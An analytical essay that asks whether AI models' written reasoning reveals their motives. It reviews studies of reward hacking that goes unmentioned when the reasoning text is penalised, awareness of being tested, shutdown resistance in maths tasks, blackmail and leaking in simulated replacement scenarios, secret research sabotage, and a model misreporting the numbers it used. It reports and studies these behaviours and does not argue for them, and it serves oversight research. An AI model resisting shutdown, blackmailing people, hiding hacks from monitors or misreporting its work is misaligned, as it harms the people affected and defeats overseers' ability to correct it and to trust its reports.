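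### Fewer words about shortcuts, more shortcuts

Training can change how likely a model is to mention a factor without reducing how much the model uses it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model.

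Google reports three changes, and they have different denominators. The frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61% relative to the start. Features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%, also in relative terms. The share of hacks that the model did not mention went from 11.2% to 36.4%, and the total there is hacks, not all solutions. Treating the 26% as a rise in the number of hacks, one can put the last two together:

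| For every 100 hacks at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%, while unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. The 61% fall must therefore be in vocabulary rather than in openly discussed hacks. The model may have used fewer of these terms in each trace, or dropped them from traces where it considered a hack and decided against it.

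A researcher who tracked the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by a quarter. In a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the pressure on the text caused the drop, though it comes from only one small run in each condition. The same problem can affect any comparison of rationales from two versions of a model, because outsiders seldom know what pressure the developer put on the text.

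### When a model suspects a test

Researchers collect many rationales in tests, and recent models often notice that they are being tested. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to sustain this over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 points out that AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

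Suspicion of being tested can change what a model does as well as what it writes, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Written suspicion is an unreliable measure of this effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses scores that Anthropic derived from Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, the scores linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, whether or not the model had written about that awareness. This figure is compatible with AISI's 96%, because a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report the direction or size of the changes in the model's choices.

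A model's stated belief that it is being tested may also be an excuse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which the model took harmful action against real people during a security test. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Coding such a rationale as "believes this is a test" would accurately describe what the model wrote, but that belief may not be why it acted.

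Researchers can plant the suspicion of being tested like any other cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task's prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one rather obvious trap.

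People who check flagged transcripts by hand can be misled by what the model wrote about its own work. According to the same post, peralice read Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions and at first thought the automatic graders were wrong to flag them, but the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers it used. To find out how much of the added line's effect shows up in writing, one would read the traces from the runs that contained the line and count those in which the model gives it as a reason for avoiding the shortcut.

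## Testing self-preservation as a motive

A model that writes about its own survival and then resists replacement seems to have stated its motive. We are justified in calling the stated reason a motive if it passes three tests. First, it must predict what the model does in new settings. Second, the model's behaviour must change when the goal changes and the rest of the situation stays the same. Third, the stated reason must explain some behaviour that rival explanations do not.

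Self-preservation can mean that a model avoids shutdown as an end in itself, whatever it is working on, or only so that it can finish its task. In the second case, the model should stop resisting shutdown once the task is done, or once it learns that obeying matters more than finishing.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, ran the experiments that started the dispute. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a notice told the model that its computer would shut down. The researchers counted the runs in which the model prevented this and kept working. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, lists the first counts, out of 100 runs each:

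| Model | No instruction about shutdown | Told "allow yourself to be shut down" |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79 | 7 |
| codex-mini | 30 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 0 |

In later runs, codex-mini prevented shutdown 47% of the time, although the prompt told it to allow shutdown even if that left the task unfinished. The researchers had also changed other parts of the setup in ways that raised the rates, so this result doesn't mean the clearer wording backfired.

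The models' explanations mostly don't point to self-preservation, although the behaviour looks like it. OpenAI withholds its models' reasoning traces, so the researchers asked the models for explanations afterwards. Many models acknowledged what they had done and wrote that they needed to finish the task. Others misreported their instructions, and one wrote that it had been told to override the shutdown.

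One of these explanations was specific enough to test. OpenAI trains its models to put a developer's instructions above a user's. When the instruction to allow shutdown was in the user's prompt, models often wrote that they had ignored it to follow the higher-ranking developer. If that was the real reason, they should have complied more when the instruction was in the developer's prompt, but they complied less. Schlatter and colleagues call the explanation a likely rationalisation, and it is a good example of a stated reason that failed to predict behaviour in a new setting.

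The researchers also varied how strongly the prompt suggested that survival was at stake. Replacing "yourself" with "the machine" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. A warning that the model would "never run again" increased resistance substantially in every model they tested. This increase is the study's best evidence for self-preservation, though the researchers think the models probably recognised such an odd warning as fiction.

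### Clearer instructions

The maths task and the shutdown instruction conflict, since a model that shuts down can't finish. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested whether this conflict explained the resistance. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

| Condition | Complied immediately |
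|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

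The 7% can't be compared directly with Palisade's figures. Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including a brief look around before complying, while Palisade counted only runs in which the model prevented the shutdown. By these measures, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 93% of the time in Google DeepMind's study and 9% in Palisade's.

Gemini's traces fit the results. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. It also often wrote that the shutdown notice might be the real puzzle. An LLM coder found this suggestion in 33% of the failures without the advance instruction and 89% of the failures with it. But there were about 930 failures without the instruction and 160 with it, so failures containing the suggestion fell from about 31% of all runs to 14%. Nobody reports how often Gemini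 wrote the same thing and complied anyway, so these figures don't show that suspicion caused the failures.

The fifth condition is strong evidence against a drive to survive as an end in itself. A model with such a drive would still have a reason to resist after finishing its work, but none of the three models resisted. By the rule of three, Gemini's true failure rate in this condition is probably below 0.3%.

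The replacement condition is weaker evidence because a clear instruction had already brought compliance to 100%. Raising the stakes at that point can reveal only a drive strong enough to override the instruction. A mild preference for survival would show up where compliance is lower, as in the 84% condition. With 1,000 runs at the raised stakes and 1,000 without, even a 5-point drop there would be clear. Palisade's "never run again" test is closer to this design, and resistance did rise in it.

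The clarified prompt also changed two things at once. It gave shutdown priority, and it told the model how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently because it read the notice as requiring inaction. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been mistaken attempts to comply.

### Palisade's reply

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival drive. They agree that much of it comes from something like a drive to complete tasks, but dispute that unclear instructions explain all of it. Ambiguity doesn't explain why resistance rose when they moved the instruction to the developer's prompt, and some models still resisted after the researchers clarified the prompts.

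The figures from Palisade's later paper, which covers 13 models, support that objection for Grok 4. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

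Thorstad argues that a single task, in which no harm was at stake and one model accounted for most of the resistance, is little evidence about resistance in a catastrophe. He also cites the DeepMind result as a sign that clearer instructions would remove the remaining resistance. That may be so, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the model for which this is most uncertain.

Palisade argues that, with enough searching, someone can probably find a prompt that removes or produces almost any behaviour, so readers need to know how hard the researchers looked. Palisade's researchers say they found shutdown resistance on about their second attempt. By contrast, Rajamanoharan and Nanda adjusted their prompt after reading Gemini's failures, though the revised prompt then worked on o3 and o4-mini without further changes.

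A critic in the comments under the DeepMind post accepts the data but isn't reassured by it. The critic argues that staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a capable model could work this out afresh on each task without a lasting wish to survive. Nanda argues that a model which takes its goals from the prompt will also take limits from the prompt, which makes it much safer than one that carries its own goals from task to task. They agree on what happened in the experiment but disagree about how well limits written in the prompt will hold as models improve, which the experiment can't show.

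### Blackmail with and without a threat

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) offers more direct text about survival. Sixteen models played Alex, an AI agent that handles a company's email. In the blackmail scenario, the emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and that he plans to replace Alex the same day. The researchers varied whether Alex faced replacement and whether its assigned goal, such as serving American interests, conflicted with the company's new direction. These are the blackmail rates for five of the models, from 100 runs each:

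| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a goal conflict. Because these experiments vary the threat and the conflict directly, they support causal claims that the text alone could not. They also show that no single motive explains every model's behavior. Survival as an end in itself can't explain GPT-4.1's 80% blackmail rate, because GPT-4.1 never blackmailed when survival was all it stood to gain. In a separate scenario with a goal conflict and a guarantee that Alex would stay in service, GPT-4.1 leaked confidential documents 99% of the time.

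Claude Opus 4 is a better candidate for a self-preservation motive. According to the emails in the threat-only condition, the replacement had the same priorities as Alex, so Alex's goals would not suffer. Some models wrote that "Self-preservation is critical". Others wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement, or reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Anthropic suspects a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

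Removing the threat of replacement doesn't isolate self-preservation, though, because it removes every reason to stop the replacement, whether the model wants to survive, protect the company or act out a familiar story about a threatened AI. One way to separate these motives would be to have the executive shut down a different system that is equally useful to the company. If Alex blackmailed him just as often to save that system, self-preservation would be a poor explanation.

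The prompt may also have supplied the motive. The version in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) instructs Alex to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". Zvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* reports an informal test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line of the system prompt, apparently this one. A reader who codes such a trace for self-preservation may be recording language the model took from the prompt, as Payne's models took words from their briefing. A full rerun on all 16 models without the line would show how much of the behaviour depends on it.

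### When the model writes that the scenario is real

In another version of the replacement scenario, the prompt told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and that it should consider which before acting. The researchers then sorted 500 runs by what the model wrote. The counts here follow from the published percentages:

| What the model wrote | Runs | Blackmailed | Rate |
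|---|---|---|---|
| This is real | 107 | 59 | 55.1% |
| This is an evaluation | 324 | 21 | 6.5% |
| No verdict | 69 | not reported | not reported |

The model blackmailed more often in runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but this doesn't show that believing so caused the blackmail. The model wrote the verdicts itself, and whatever led it to write one verdict may also have led it to blackmail. All 500 runs started from the same prompt, so the cause can't be a difference in the prompt, but it could be a difference in the text before the verdict. A trace that begins by listing what is odd about the emails may make both a verdict of "evaluation" and caution more likely, while one that begins with the minutes left before the shutdown may do the same for "real" and drastic action. The verdict could also be an excuse, if a model already likely to blackmail tends to write whatever makes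 blackmail seem to matter.

To explain the whole gap, a hidden factor that fully determined whether the model blackmailed would have to be present in 55.1% of the "real" traces and 6.5% of the "evaluation" traces, making it about 8.5 times as common in the first group. A weaker factor would need a larger ratio. An imbalance that large would be hard to believe in a medical study, but it is more plausible here because an early sentence in a trace can influence everything after it.

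Anthropic acknowledges that the written verdicts may not reflect what the model believes. It also suggests that models normally assume a scenario is real, because the high blackmail rates of the ordinary runs return only when the model writes that the scenario is real. But the 55% rate in those runs is well below the 86% and 96% in the ordinary runs. Across all 500 runs, the rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on how often the model blackmailed in the runs without a verdict. So adding the notice sharply reduced blackmail, and this comparison is better evidence than the split by verdict because the researchers controlled which runs included the notice. It doesn't show why the notice worked. The notice may have made the model suspect a test, or just deliberate for longer.

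The follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), handles the same kind of split more carefully. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated research project in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in an evaluation, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. Lynch and colleagues write that this doesn't show that awareness of a test caused the sabotage, and that such small groups are weak evidence either way. To judge why a model acted, they look at what it seemed to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote, and how its behaviour changed in similar versions of the scenario. They also note that Anthropic has since made substantial progress against the original blackmail behaviour, so the blackmail rates above describe older models.

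### Regenerating a trace from one sentence

*Thought Branches* tests the sentences themselves. Macar and colleagues used four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, and collected 20 traces from each that ended in blackmail. The procedure runs as follows:

1. An LLM coder assigns each sentence to one of six categories, such as urgency, finding leverage, forming a plan, or self-preservation.
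2. The researchers pick a sentence, delete it and everything after it, and have the model continue 100 times from that point.
3. They keep the continuations in which the new sentence means something different from the deleted one, judged by comparing embeddings.
4. An LLM coder sorts the final responses into six outcomes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.
5. The researchers compare these outcomes with those from continuations that keep the original sentence.

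A model often writes a deleted idea again a few sentences later, which hides the effect of deleting it. So the researchers repeat the deletion wherever the idea comes back. The number of deletions needed before it stays away is the sentence's *resilience*. They then measure the sentence's importance using only traces in which the idea never returns:

importance = sum over outcomes of p(without) × ln[p(without) / p(with)]

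Here p(with) and p(without) are the probabilities of an outcome with the idea present and with it removed. The measure, called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when removing the idea doesn't change the probabilities of the outcomes.

Self-preservation sentences, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove. They stopped reappearing after about one to four deletions. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that form a plan. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes, and the model blackmailed half the time with the sentence, an importance of 0.003 would mean that removing the sentence changed the blackmail rate by about 4 percentage points, and 0.001 would mean a change of about 2.

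The researchers also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other traces had little effect, and the models often ignored or overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point worked much better, in some cases eliminating blackmail completely. Inserted self-preservation sentences had little effect either way. Testing the "real" and "evaluation" verdicts by pasting in handwritten ones could therefore produce a false null result. It would be better to stop each trace just before the verdict, let the model write its own many times, and compare what follows each one, so that the earlier text is identical for both verdicts.

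### A sentence is not a goal

*Thought Branches* is good evidence that writing about survival did little to cause blackmail in these traces. It is much weaker evidence about whether survival was a goal, because deleting a sentence about survival leaves the shutdown emails in the prompt, and the model can respond to them without writing about survival. Anthropic removed the threat and found no blackmail in the control condition, while Macar and colleagues removed the sentence and found almost no change. These results are compatible because the threat can affect the model's behavior even if the sentence about survival does not.

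The importance of plan sentences doesn't reveal the model's motive for forming the plan either. A sentence proposing to threaten the executive nearly states the decision, so deleting it will change the outcome.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how a cause can change a model's answer without any single sentence being responsible. The researchers took traces in which a hint had changed the answer but was never mentioned, and moved the first part of each trace into a prompt that had no hint. The longer the transplanted part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was mostly gradual. The hint had biased many small choices, and the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30% less often. A goal could bias a trace in the same way. To test this, one could move the opening of a trace written under the replacement threat into a prompt without the threat,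 and see whether the model still moves toward blackmail.

Macar and colleagues call their result on self-preservation a null finding and say it isn't definitive. It is also narrow, because it comes from one scenario, uses traces that had already ended in blackmail, and leaves out Claude Opus 4, the model with the highest blackmail rate under threat alone. The result isn't fully independent of the DeepMind test, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

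### The chimpanzee comparison

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute think that the whole field draws such conclusions too easily (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They compare research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting his signs without realising it.

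Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms:

- *Anecdote*: researchers build claims on striking examples without showing how common they are.
- *Missing controls*: many studies show only that models sometimes misbehave, which random error could also produce.
- *Weak theory*: nobody has specified what would count as scheming. If a prompt asks a model to recommend one dessert and adds that another is better, the model may waver between them, and nobody would be alarmed. They argue that wavering between a task and a shutdown instruction is formally the same.
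- *Mentalistic language*: words such as "willing" and "pretending" attribute beliefs and desires to systems that can play many roles. An actor who plays a gangster doesn't thereby want to hurt anyone.

They consider the objection that the traces openly show scheming and answer that traces are suggestive but may reflect only part of what determines the output.

Evan Hubinger, a co-author of *Agentic Misalignment*, welcomes the paper and accepts much of it. He agrees that an anecdote can show only that something is possible. He thinks the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. Studies of how likely a model is to misbehave especially need them, because researchers can easily get misbehaviour just by asking for it. Studies of what a model is capable of usually need them too. But red-teaming tries to disprove a claim such as "the model always follows its specification", and a single counterexample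 is enough to do that. He counts *Agentic Misalignment* as red-teaming and rejects the suggestion that it "admitted" only in an appendix how contrived its scenario was.

He largely rejects the complaint about language, arguing that if a model plays characters that have beliefs and desires, "belief" and "desire" are the right words for describing them. The usual assistant is the character people mostly deal with, so its desires matter for safety even if the underlying network has none.

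The experiments partly support both positions. Palisade and Anthropic both report rates of the behaviour over a hundred or more runs, so that evidence is more than anecdotal. The evidence about the models' reasons is still anecdotal, because *Agentic Misalignment* quotes self-preservation sentences without counting how many blackmail traces contain one.

Hubinger is right that the main text openly explains how the scenario closes off other options, and the study has a proper control condition. But his defence covers only the claim that these models can end up blackmailing someone. The study also describes models as "independently and intentionally" choosing harm and traces the behaviour to threats and goal conflicts. Those claims are about why models act, so by his own account they need the stricter standard. In the shutdown dispute, moving the notice to the end of the task as an extra control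 did more to identify the motive than any of the models' explanations.

The dessert comparison explains Gemini's behaviour well, because the model stopped wavering once the prompt gave a clear order of priority. It explains Grok 4 less well, since that model still resisted in 67% of runs with the priority stated. It also doesn't explain the effect of "never run again", unless the models took that line as a clue in a puzzle. Nobody in these studies ran the most direct test, which is to replace the shutdown with a harmless interruption, such as an order to stop and start on a different set of problems. If models ignored that order just as often, their resistance would not be specific to shutdown.

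The argument about language also depends on a question that can be tested. Both sides accept that the model may be playing the part of Alex. If the wish to survive belongs only to that character, it should disappear when the name, the office and the line about continuing to pursue goals are removed. If it belongs to the usual assistant, it should reappear in ordinary work that happens to include news of a replacement. "Motive" would then be a useful word, because it would predict behavior outside the scenario that suggested it.

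### Looking inside the model

All of these experiments use only models' text inputs and outputs. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* argues that behaviour is becoming a poorer guide to motivation, because a model may behave well out of shared values or because it recognises a test. Palisade also plans to study models' internal activity with methods such as activation steering, which strengthens or weakens a pattern of activity while the model runs.

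To test for self-preservation, a researcher would first look for a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when a model reasons about its own shutdown than when it reasons about someone else's. Finding the pattern active during blackmail would prove little, since the emails are about shutdown and any model that understood them would represent shutdown. The researcher would have to weaken the pattern, check that the model still understood the emails, and see whether blackmail became less common. If the same motive drives resistance in the maths task, weakening the pattern should reduce that resistance too. A drop in both behaviours would support a shared motive more strongly than any sentence in the traces.

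Palisade Research thinks that explaining what drives a model will probably require tools that don't exist yet. A tool that translates internal activity into words, like the one in Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube's Prisoner's Dilemma study, produces text that also needs interpreting and can misdescribe that activity. Outside researchers also can't steer Claude Opus 4 or o3, because steering requires access to a model's weights, which they don't have for either model.
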